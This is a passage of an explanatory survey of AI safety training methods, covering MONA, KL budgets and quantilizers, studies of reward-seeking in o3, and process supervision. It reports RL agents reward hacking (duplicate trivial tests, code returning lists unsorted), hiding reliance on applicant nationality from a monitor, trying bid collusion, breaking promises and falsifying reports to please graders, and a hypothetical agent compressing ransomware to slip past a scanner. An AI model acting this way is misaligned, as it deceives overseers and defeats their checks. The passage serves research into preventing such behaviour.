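They trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. After 300 to 400 updates, both kinds of agent were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, an ordinary RL agent tested only single words and an empty string. A MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces. By about 500 updates, ordinary RL had led to open reward hacking. On a list-sorting problem, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA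 agent submitted code that sorted the list.

Agents trained with ordinary RL earned more reward in training than MONA agents but did worse on the hidden tests. Both received the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from ordinary RL also using the reward for the code to train the writing of the tests.

Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agents did not write trivial tests, which are correct and so should earn full marks at the test-writing step. Lindner said that the model does not tend to write them at the start of training, and nothing in MONA pushes it that way. He also suspected that the rater gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions did not mention comprehensiveness, and he thought this was probably the main reason. The team has not run the experiment with a rater that scores correctness alone. Lindner argued that the imperfect rater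 is a fair model of a human reviewer, who might miss a lot but would find ten identical tests odd.

MONA's protection at this step therefore depended on the rater giving bad tests at least slightly lower marks, or on the habits the model already had. If the set-up for a hack scored exactly as well as honest work, MONA would not push the agent towards either. The researchers later reported that in early versions of the environment the model rarely tried reward hacking, and ordinary RL then produced well-behaved agents too. The experiment shows how each method responds once the model has tried a hack, but gives little idea of how often models would try one.

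The Loan Applications experiment also has two steps. An agent reads a request for a $5,000 loan, writes a summary, and then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the summary from 0 to 10 for any mention of the applicant's nationality, and the agent loses up to 1 point of reward depending on the score. The decision earns 1 if it matches the correct answer in the data and −1 if it doesn't.

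The researchers deliberately biased the applications they generated. Whether the applicant's income exceeds their expenses predicts the correct answer 70% of the time. Nationality predicts it every time, because the correct answer is "accept" for all Welsh applicants and "reject" for all English ones. An agent that ignores nationality can earn at most 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 on average for its decisions, so a higher score suggests that the agent is using nationality.

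Across five seeds for each method, the MONA agents reached a reward of roughly 0.4 and the ordinary RL agents scored higher. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 for both, so it gave no warning. To find out what drove the decisions, the researchers swapped the nationality on each application and left everything else, including the correct answer, unchanged. The ordinary RL agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' reward barely changed. The ordinary RL agents were therefore basing their decisions on nationality, even though the monitor had found almost no mention of it.

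In a revised version of the paper a few months later, the researchers reported that they had once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so agents were rewarded for mentioning nationality. The ordinary RL agents still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention it before they began training it. If so, the penalty didn't cause the concealment, and removing the monitor from training would not have prevented it.

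The revision also examines whether this was multi-step reward hacking. The researchers gave the agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini model and compared its decisions with the agents' own. Early in training, the ordinary RL agents gained little from making the decision themselves, so the trick was mostly in the summary. Later they gained much more, which suggests that the agents had learned to coordinate the two steps. Only the later trick clearly fits the definition of multi-step reward hacking.

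The researchers use an imagined case to show why this matters for agents trained against monitors. An agent that earns money by operating a computer discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a scanner on outgoing code catches the ransomware. If the developer uses ordinary RL and penalises the agent when the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, because the overseer sees no reason to think compressed code is more useful. This works even if the overseer hasn't thought of the trick.

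Another experiment with language models, in the Auction environment, gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit for every auction and earned the difference between that limit and the price it paid. The limits were set so that each agent had the higher one in half of the auctions. The researchers expected MONA agents, which learned from one auction at a time, to bid up to their limits, and they did. They expected ordinary RL agents to take turns, letting the bidder with the higher limit win for as little as a penny.

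The ordinary RL agents tried several ways of cooperating. Some told each other their limits, and others signalled a high limit with an opening bid of 0.0001 and a low one with 0.01. This briefly raised their rewards, but they always went back to competing. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, in which two agents were learning at the same time and episodes were much longer. Since ordinary RL never settled on cooperating, the behaviour MONA was supposed to prevent, the experiment could not compare the two methods.

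### Camera Dropbox, step by step

Long episodes were difficult to study with language models, so the researchers used a toy problem based on one that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two blocks and a hole. It earns 1 each time it pushes a block into the hole and loses 0.01 on every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The researchers want it to deliver only one block, so a camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. But the agent can push one block in front of the camera, deliver the other undetected, and then deliver the first.

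Suppose the honest solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 25, putting the first block in the hole at step 16. The honest solution earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the hack earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Which one looks better from the starting position depends on how many steps of reward the training counts. Without approval, the totals are as follows.

| Steps of reward counted | Honest solution (8 steps) | Hack (25 steps) |
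|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 25 or more | 0.92 | 1.75 |

The hack earns more reward only if training looks far enough ahead to include the second block. Ordinary RL counts reward over the whole episode, so it favours the hack. When training counts only a single step, every move gets a reward of −0.01 and the agent has no incentive to go in any particular direction, which is why MONA needs approval.

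The researchers set the approval for a move to the total reward that an agent playing the game as intended could expect from the new position. A first move along the honest route leaves 7 steps to go, so its approval is 0.93, and it scores 0.92 after the 0.01 penalty for moving. Suppose the hack begins with a move the other way, which leaves the honest solution 9 steps away, so its approval is 0.91 and it scores 0.90. The honest move scores 0.02 higher, and the extra block the hack would bring later doesn't affect either score.

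In the experiment, the agent trained one step at a time never learned the hack, and hacking became more common as the researchers lengthened the horizon. They also added random noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. This makes sense because the differences in approval are so small. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels they tried, would hide a gap of 0.02, but a real reward of 1 within the horizon would still stand out. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons.

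With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task but hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. In another variant, the agent had to use up to three semi-transparent blocks to hide the hole from the camera. When the hack needed more blocks, agents could train with a longer horizon without learning it. Outside a toy problem, a developer would not know how long the shortest hack is, and would have to guess low.

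These results came from an algorithm that calculates the value of every position. The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network and PPO, a common RL algorithm, running each method ten times, and found the same contrast. They also started MONA training from an agent that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. MONA's rewards can therefore train an agent to stop hacking, not merely steer it away from ever trying the hack.

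The overseer in Camera Dropbox was unusually well informed, though. The researchers derived its approval from a corrected reward that subtracts 1 for every block after the first, so the overseer in effect knew that the second block was unwanted. The two language-model experiments are better evidence that MONA can work when the overseer doesn't know what the hack is, although their episodes had only two steps.

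### Where approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Further down the list, approval depends more on the actual results of the agent's actions. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves a step if it would help. At step 6 of the bug fix, a reviewer would ask whether this test would help them repair the checkout. This limits the agent to plans that the reviewer could carry out, which the researchers think is probably too strict.

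Judging a plan is easier than devising one, so the overseer can estimate how useful a step is without seeing what the agent does next, by assuming it will carry on with the task. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases and used it in the main versions of their experiments.

An overseer who wants the agent to find plans beyond their own understanding can get the forecast from a stronger predictor, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market. The announcement of MONA listed prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, but the paper warns, as Lindner does, that traders might bet on a trick they had spotted. In the loan experiment, they might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, and their high forecast would lead the overseer to approve the summary.

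A still less safe option is for the overseer to finish the task, in a simulator or for real, and base the approval on the result. The researchers tested a version of this in the loan experiment, with a frozen model in the overseer's place. After the agent wrote its summary, the frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but the hacking came back because the agent could exploit the frozen model's later step instead of its own. The agents learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality without mentioning it, and swapping the nationalities once again changed the results.

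If the agent itself finishes the task in the simulator, most of the benefit disappears. The remaining benefit is that the agent has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. With a perfect simulator, the incentives would be much like ordinary RL's, and a developer might as well use ordinary RL inside it. If the overseer lets the episode run in the real environment and calculates approval from the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary RL.

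Nobody has yet mapped this range in a realistic setting, and it is unclear how an overseer would keep up with an agent that operates a computer all day. A commenter on the announcement by Farquhar and colleagues worried that such an agent would learn actions that look good to the judges but accomplish little. Another participant replied with the example of booking a table. If the overseer mistakenly approved a click on the restaurant's menu, it would next approve returning to the booking page, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. The participant also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action and making each step much larger than a single click, perhaps a hundred clicks, but did not say how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

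Another participant in the discussion proposed that a person choose between two possible next steps while AI debaters argue for each. The person would mark down a step they couldn't follow, even if it was correct. This would need testing at scale, because the next step becomes harder for a person to judge as the agent's record of work grows.

### A reproduction with a learned overseer

The best-informed overseer in the original experiments was a formula, which a developer training a real agent would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath tried replacing the formula with an overseer that has to learn from examples. Heath first repackaged the public code, reran the calculation over every position, and checked the published comparison between ordinary RL and MONA. Ordinary RL agents hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%.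 MONA agents never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These percentages come from data files the original team released, so they confirm the published analysis but do not independently replicate the training.

Heath added a learned overseer, made up of two simple classifiers trained on samples of the agent's moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

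Heath attributes the low figure mainly to too little training. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most configurations only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to hack, so a 0% hacking rate is weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe. Heath also suggests that the classifiers may have been too poor to teach any coherent behaviour. Running the same set-up for a million steps could show whether the agent learns the task, the hack, or neither. He used AI coding tools to write some of the code and run some of the experiments, and he published the settings and outputs so that others can check them.

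### Problems that MONA leaves in place

Single-step reward hacking still occurred in the coding experiment, where some agents hard-coded the expected answer to every test. The length penalty limited this, because a program with a special case for every test is long. Lindner said it happened more often under ordinary RL than under MONA, though he didn't know why. Flattery by chat assistants is also single-step reward hacking, since a single response can win approval by agreeing with the user.

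MONA rests on the assumption that single-step hacks are easier to catch and do less damage than multi-step ones. An agent has fewer ways to deceive a reviewer in one step than in ten, and a reviewer who approves each step from a familiar position is less likely to face a situation that no person has seen before. The researchers expect single-step hacks to result more often in useless work than in an agent gathering power. This expectation depends on each step having small effects as well as being short, because a single command can delete a database or send a message to a million customers.

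MONA also does not remove goals that an agent picked up elsewhere in its training. The researchers raise the possibility that an agent could reason about its own situation and take a single action that binds its later selves, such as writing an instruction into a file that every future session reads. MONA would discourage this only if the overseer objected to the instruction when the agent wrote it.

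## Keeping imitation of human text as the main source of ability

MONA does not change any aims that a model acquired before RL began. Supporters of keeping imitation dominant consider that earlier stage safer. They expect a model that learned its skills from human text to approach tasks in ways people recognise, and they expect it to do so less as developers add RL.

### Versions of the proposal

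The simplest version limits RL's share of the compute, say to 5%, and spends the rest on pretraining. A stricter rule would limit the kind and amount of RL regardless of its share, for instance by allowing RL on preference ratings, as used from 2022 to 2024, but not on long tasks with outcome-based rewards. A developer could also run any amount of RL while using a penalty or a hard limit to keep the model's behaviour close to that of the imitator it started from.

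Scaffolding adds ability without further training. It is ordinary software that calls a language model many times, gives it tools, and feeds the output of one call into the next. For the bug fix, a scaffold might ask the model to list possible causes of the crash, use a fresh call to write a test and another to criticise it, and only then request the edit. Nobody trains the model on the final test results, so it gets no reward for a weak test at step 6, and people can read each message between calls. Supporters argue that the model's guess about what a person would do shapes every step. They add that better scaffolding lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. A user can still give such an agent a harmful goal.

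The purest version uses the base model as a predictor, without RL or fine-tuning. Users prompt it with the opening of a document whose likely continuation contains what they want, such as the first page of a research paper. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and his co-authors, examines the risks of relying on predictors this way.

In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that language models have picked up a workable version of human values by imitating text, even though people have never managed to define those values formally. If a user asks GPT-4 for a plan to manufacture paperclips, it does not suggest turning the solar system into paperclips, and it does not count killing all living things as a cure for cancer. Training like o1's rewards whatever leads to correct answers, which in Demski's view brings back the old problem of specifying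 exactly what one wants. He concedes that the model's concepts are rough copies that would fail under heavy optimisation, which is also a reason to keep RL light.

A commenter on the post ranked four designs from safest to least safe: pretrained models with a little RLHF and a lot of scaffolding, models with long chains of thought and special measures to keep that reasoning an accurate record, the same models without those measures, and models that reason in internal signals instead of text. The commenter predicted exactly the reverse order for capability. Another commenter doubted that RL would move models so far from human language, arguing that o1 seems to rely on its pretrained predictions when it chooses its next move, and that ambitious real-world goals provide too little data to change the model drastically. Mathematics might be an exception, because a computer can check unlimited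 numbers of proofs.

Byrnes accepts that imitation accounts for most of what current models can do, but this does little to reassure him. In *Foom & Doom 2* he expects a later, more brain-like kind of AI whose competence comes entirely from RL. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) he argues that a superintelligent AI would differ systematically from today's language models even if it grew out of research on them. A commenter on that post suggested an optimist might reply that RL on top of imitation could produce a goal-directed AI whose goals are still human-like. The two sides disagree about whether the character a model gets from imitation survives once most of its ability comes from RL.

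### Measuring distance from an imitator

Holding a model close to an imitator needs a definition of "close". Jessica Taylor studied one approach, the quantilizer, in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions the imitator might take by reward, then keeps the best-scoring ones until their probabilities under the imitator add up to a chosen fraction, such as 1%. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to those probabilities. At 1%, each action it keeps becomes 100 times as likely as before, and it never takes the rest. If the imitator takes some action once in a million times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 times, even if a faulty reward gives the action an enormous score.

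The more common approach uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(a) is the trained model's probability of action a, and β(a) is the imitator's, the divergence is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/β(a)]

summed over all actions. The unit is the nat. The formula gives the average evidence an observer would gain, by watching the trained model act, that it is not the imitator. A KL penalty subtracts some multiple of this number from the reward, and a KL budget forbids the number from exceeding a limit.

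Suppose a model has a budget of 1 nat and spends all of it on the one-in-a-million action, leaving the other actions in their old proportions. If the action's new probability is q, the divergence is

q ln(q/0.000001) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.999999)

With q at 0.095, the first term is about 1.09 and the second about −0.09, which sum to 1. The budget therefore allows the action about 9.5% of the time, roughly 950 times the quantilizer's limit. Because KL is an average over everything the model does, the model can depart extremely from the imitator one time in ten and stay within the budget if it behaves like the imitator the rest of the time.

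The quantilizer allows more total change than a 1-nat budget, but spreads the change more evenly. Keeping only the top 1% of actions is a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The contrast is clearest when both methods use the same total divergence.

| Fraction the quantilizer keeps | Divergence from the imitator | Quantilizer's limit on a one-in-a-million action | Limit under a KL budget of the same size |
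|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.3 nats | 1 in 100,000 | about 20% |
| Top 1% | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 | about 38% |
| Top 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 | about 55% |

The quantilizer's limit on how much more likely an output can become also applies to good ideas. In Byrnes's made-up figures, a pretrained model has a 0.1% chance of writing a correct proof. Even with a perfect ranking, a top-1% quantilizer could raise that to at most 10%, whereas RL reached 30%.

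Developers can approximate a quantilizer by having the imitator make 100 attempts and keeping the best one, which makes any particular attempt at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the imitator tried once. They would have to rank complete attempts, because if they picked the best of 100 options at each of the thirty steps in the bug fix, the factors of 100 would multiply and the limit would soon be too loose to be useful. Small risks also add up over many sessions. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing some disaster per session could cause about a hundred disasters in a million sessions.

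### When the imitator is unsure what people would do

Both methods measure distance from a model of people rather than from people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that two things can both be close to a third in KL divergence while one is infinitely far from the other. Suppose an engineer would never delete a customer database, but an imitator trained on limited data gives this a chance of 1 in 1,000. An agent that deletes the database once in 1,000 times then has a divergence of 0 from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the engineer.

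Their main theorem shows how an RL agent could exploit the imitator's uncertainty. They assume an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, after which the person switches to maximising reward. Both fit the past equally well, so the imitator cannot rule out the second hypothesis and can only give it less weight, according to how much longer its program is.

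If the extra instructions took 20 bits, for example, the weight would be at least 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An agent could then wait for the new event and behave as the second hypothesis predicts, for a one-off penalty of at most about 14 nats. Continuing to behave that way would add almost nothing to the penalty, however long it went on. A reward-maximising strategy can have a short description even when its consequences are complicated, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that only a fairly tight limit on the total penalty over the agent's whole lifetime would prevent this.

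More data from well-behaved people barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, or harder to describe, but the researchers prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that they used both as the imitator and as the starting point for RL. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the untrained model played the student. Another model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. They first tried the usual fixed penalty for each token but could not find a good setting. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one prevented it from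 learning anything. They therefore built a model that could not exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the rating model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, and each later silence used little more. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time. In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of cases and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

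A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent when the student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." The imitator had therefore overestimated how often people behave this way, and RL exploited the error. When conversations were longer but had the same total budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones in the 10-nat runs and more common in the 20-nat runs, even though the divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to track divergence over the whole episode.

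The experiment shows that an agent can stay within a small budget and still act in a way no teacher would. It does not show that dangerous strategies are simple, and the theorem matters in practice only if they are. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. The study also used a single base model, a crude reward and only six agents, after the researchers discarded one that had learned little.

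Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about people assigns to it. If one of those hypotheses gives deleting the database a probability of 0, so does the imitator, and no policy within a finite KL budget of the imitator can delete it. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the imitator's chance of asking a person for help, which shrinks towards zero as it learns. With high probability, a KL budget measured from this imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so the researchers could not test it. They also accept that staying close to people would limit how far an AI could surpass them.

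A quantilizer would also suffer from the original imitator's uncertainty, but it limits the effect of small errors. If the imitator wrongly gives deletion a chance of 1 in a million, the quantilizer can raise that at most a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. If the imitator wrongly gives it a chance of 1 in 100, the limit gives no protection.

### What heavier RL does to a model's motives

Supporters of imitation also claim that heavy RL changes a model's reasons for what it does, and the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's o3. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described part of it in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They examined versions of o3 saved during RL that trained only for ability, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor a scenario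 beyond what the scenario describes.

Metagaming, which includes reasoning about graders, became more common as RL continued, in tests of both ability and conduct. In conduct tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the RL had not included such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. Bad behaviour did not clearly increase along with metagaming. In a test with a survey about power-seeking, the model's rate of misaligned actions was high from the start and showed no significant net change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no instance of the model adopting a villainous persona, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this training.

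A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They define **reward-seeking** as the degree to which a model keeps track of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that always skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking but need not be reward-seeking. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

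A model's good behaviour alone cannot show whether it wants to please the grader or to do what its developers intend, because both usually call for the same action. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and training manuals that described a fictional world. They could not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised the statement as a test and chose the answer that would look good.

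The researchers first described only one party's preference, such as the grader's liking for a certain coding style. The model then often assumed that other parties agreed, so its behaviour did not reveal whom it was trying to please. They solved this by giving two parties conflicting preferences. They implanted in one copy of the model the belief that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and in another copy the reverse. If the first copy writes in style A much more often than the second, the model is following the grader.

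They applied the method to four saved versions of o3, using three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew between the early and late versions, while the influence of the others relative to one another changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and uneven in the others.

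A further experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and a company leadership that demanded honesty. The other condition swapped these preferences. The model broke its promise in the following proportion of attempts:

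| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was rewarded. RL had made its honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model had to choose whether to falsify regulatory reports.

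Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. In the three other evaluations, it suggested that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL until they cheated by editing their test files. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model. Redwood had already thought that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the cheating more thoroughly.

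These results support the claim that outcome-based RL can make a model give more weight to its grader. They are much weaker evidence about how much RL is too much. The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and compare early RL with late RL, so they include no version trained by imitation alone. The models had also received no safety training. The implanted beliefs are another possible source of error. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, and they say that a null result on a new model could simply mean that the documents had failed to implant the beliefs.

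Later safety training had mixed effects. According to OpenAI, metagaming in the falsified-reports test fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of the ability-focused RL to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model would underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the improvement on the falsified reports came from better motives or from learning not to write the reasoning down.

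RL can also improve conduct if it rewards the right things. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. They report improvements across dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training, that held up when testers tried to undo them. This is evidence against treating all RL as harmful. It does not settle what motivates the models, because a model whose motive is to please graders could also score well on those benchmarks. Applying the method of conflicting beliefs before and after this training would test motive more directly.

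### Imitating people who deceive

An imitator can lie, flatter and seek power, because people do these things and write about them at length. Keeping a model close to an imitator protects best against behaviour that people almost never show. If people cheat in 1% of attempts at some task, and cheating scores highest, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of attempts will cheat every time. The bug-fix example has this weakness, since a tired programmer might well write a test that checks only for a crash. A developer who relied on imitation would still need a reward that penalizes ordinary human dishonesty.

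People who scheme also face limits that a model imitating them may not. They need sleep and allies, and can be in only one place. A model that copies a fraudster's reasoning could run in thousands of sessions at once, so a tendency that is tolerable in one person could do far more damage in a widely used model.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* lists two of the risks of asking an imitator for more than people can do, that the supposed predictor is really a deceptive agent, and that its predictions are unsafe even though they correctly describe what people would write. The more impressive the text a user asks for, the less likely it is that an ordinary person wrote it. If a user sets up a document from the future that contains a complete cure for ageing, a good predictor might give the highest probability to a powerful AI being the author, and then write as that AI would, whatever its aims.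 The danger grows with the probability the predictor gives to such an AI already existing. Imitation is therefore safest when it is limited to things people have already done.

### Compute share as a measure

A limit on RL's share of compute is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but the share is a poor guide to RL's influence on behaviour. If a developer uses 95 units of compute for pretraining and 5 for RL, then increases both tenfold, the share is still 5%, but the model gets ten times as much RL. If the worry is that a model learns to track its grader over many rewarded attempts, the number and kind of attempts matter more than the share.

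The same amount of RL compute can also influence models to very different degrees. Much of the compute in RL goes into generating the model's attempts. A thirty-step bug fix may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a single reward of 0 or 1, while a short arithmetic problem returns a reward after a few hundred tokens. Two developers who use the same amount of compute for RL could therefore give their models very different numbers of rewards and very different incentives to plan ahead.

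In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes and his interviewer discuss fine-tuning and RL with verifiable rewards as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning a tendency to choose actions for their results. A thin layer may still decide what a model does when honest work and high reward conflict. Højmark and colleagues produced their grader-pleasing model with a relatively small amount of fine-tuning data, and on short programming tasks it followed the grader's preference over the user's by 81 percentage points. The *Alignment Pretraining* results on text about AI suggest that pretraining can still influence a model after a good deal of later training. The share of compute spent on each stage of training doesn't show either effect.

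Developers could limit something closer to the outcome they care about than compute. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the KL divergence over whole episodes, which measures how far RL has moved a model from its base but can miss a rare, extreme action. Measuring the grader's influence at regular points during RL would address motives more directly. Højmark and colleagues suggest this might give early warning of reward hacking, but they have not tested it during a live training run. Developers could pause training or change methods in response to either measure, whereas a compute limit applies equally whether RL makes models more honest or less honest.

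### Training on text that earlier models wrote

Most versions of the proposal assume that developers can tell imitation from RL, but the distinction blurs when one model's output becomes the next model's training data. The writer gwern argued, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce such data. When o1 finds the right answer to a problem, a developer can remove the dead ends that came before it and train a successor on the clean solution. The successor learns by imitation, and a developer could count the compute as pretraining or fine-tuning, but the solutions it imitates are a product of RL.

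Selecting successful attempts also works like a reward. Suppose a developer has a model make 100 attempts at each task, trains the next model to imitate the attempt with the best test results, and repeats the process. Each round can make a given trick up to 100 times as likely. If a trick always scores best and the imitation is accurate, one that the first model used once in a million attempts could reach about 1 in 10,000 after one round, 1 in 100 after two, 63% after three and nearly every attempt after four. No round would include RL in the usual sense, and each would stay within a quantilizer's limit relative to the previous model.

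The grader-pleasing model shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Højmark and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-120b to try to please the grader, kept the attempts in which it did so, and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the grader looked like its own aim. They then trained it to imitate the rewritten attempts, using only supervised fine-tuning, and it became a strong reward-seeker.

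A rule about imitation would therefore have to cover where the text came from as well as how the model learns from it. A strict rule would allow only text that people wrote, which becomes harder to ensure as model output spreads across the web. A looser rule would allow model-written text if the model that wrote it had little RL training and nobody selected the text by its results. Distance limits would likewise have to be measured from an original model trained to imitate human text. If a developer measured each model only against its predecessor, its models could move far from human text in a few generations.

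## Rewarding the process instead of the outcome

When developers train a model only on the earlier attempts that got the best results, those results shape the model even though it learns by imitation. Supporters of process supervision want to keep results out of training altogether and reward a model only for steps that a reviewer judges good.

### Ought's case for supervising steps

In their 2022 essay for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun use MuZero as an example of the outcome end of their spectrum. The program reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. One part looks like a model of the game, but training adjusts all the parts together to increase reward, so that part need not represent the game in a way people could follow. At the process end, people split a task into pieces that make sense on their own and supervise each piece directly.

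People already review medical research this way. Someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements might clarify the question, search for papers, then check whether each study covered similar people, whether it was a randomised trial, and how likely it was to be biased. They would summarise the studies that passed, or broaden the question and search again if none did. An AI could learn each step from demonstrations or feedback, without anyone waiting to see whether the supplements worked.

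Many tasks allow either approach, or a mixture. A developer could train an AI business adviser on which past decisions earned the highest returns, or train it to imitate decisions that a well-informed supervisor judged good before the results were known. In a mixture, the developer could use the supervisor's judgement to narrow the choice to a few decisions that look about equally good, and a prediction of long-term results to pick one.

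Ought's short-term argument is that AI trained only on outcomes will improve fastest at tasks with plentiful outcome data, such as keeping people watching videos, designing toxic molecules and persuading someone in a short conversation. Ought thinks society most needs help with tasks for which outcome data are scarce or unobtainable, such as predicting the long-term effects of a vaccine, planning government policy and doing research on AI alignment.

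The long-term argument is that nobody can write down everything they want from a powerful system, so outcome training relies on measures that can't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. A capable enough system would raise the measure in the easiest way, which might include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Both arguments depend on people being able to divide long tasks into short pieces that a reviewer can judge. Ought calls dividing tasks this way the fundamental problem in building a process-based system.

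### Two kinds of step score

Researchers use "process supervision" for two practices that have different effects on safety. In the sense Ought intended, a person, or a model trained on human judgments, decides whether a step is sound. In the other sense, software estimates how likely a step is to lead to the right final answer.

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses a typical example of the second kind as a baseline. A language model receives a solution up to a certain step and writes eight continuations, and a program checks the outcome of each. If six of the eight succeed, the step might score 0.75, without anyone reading the step to decide whether it makes sense.

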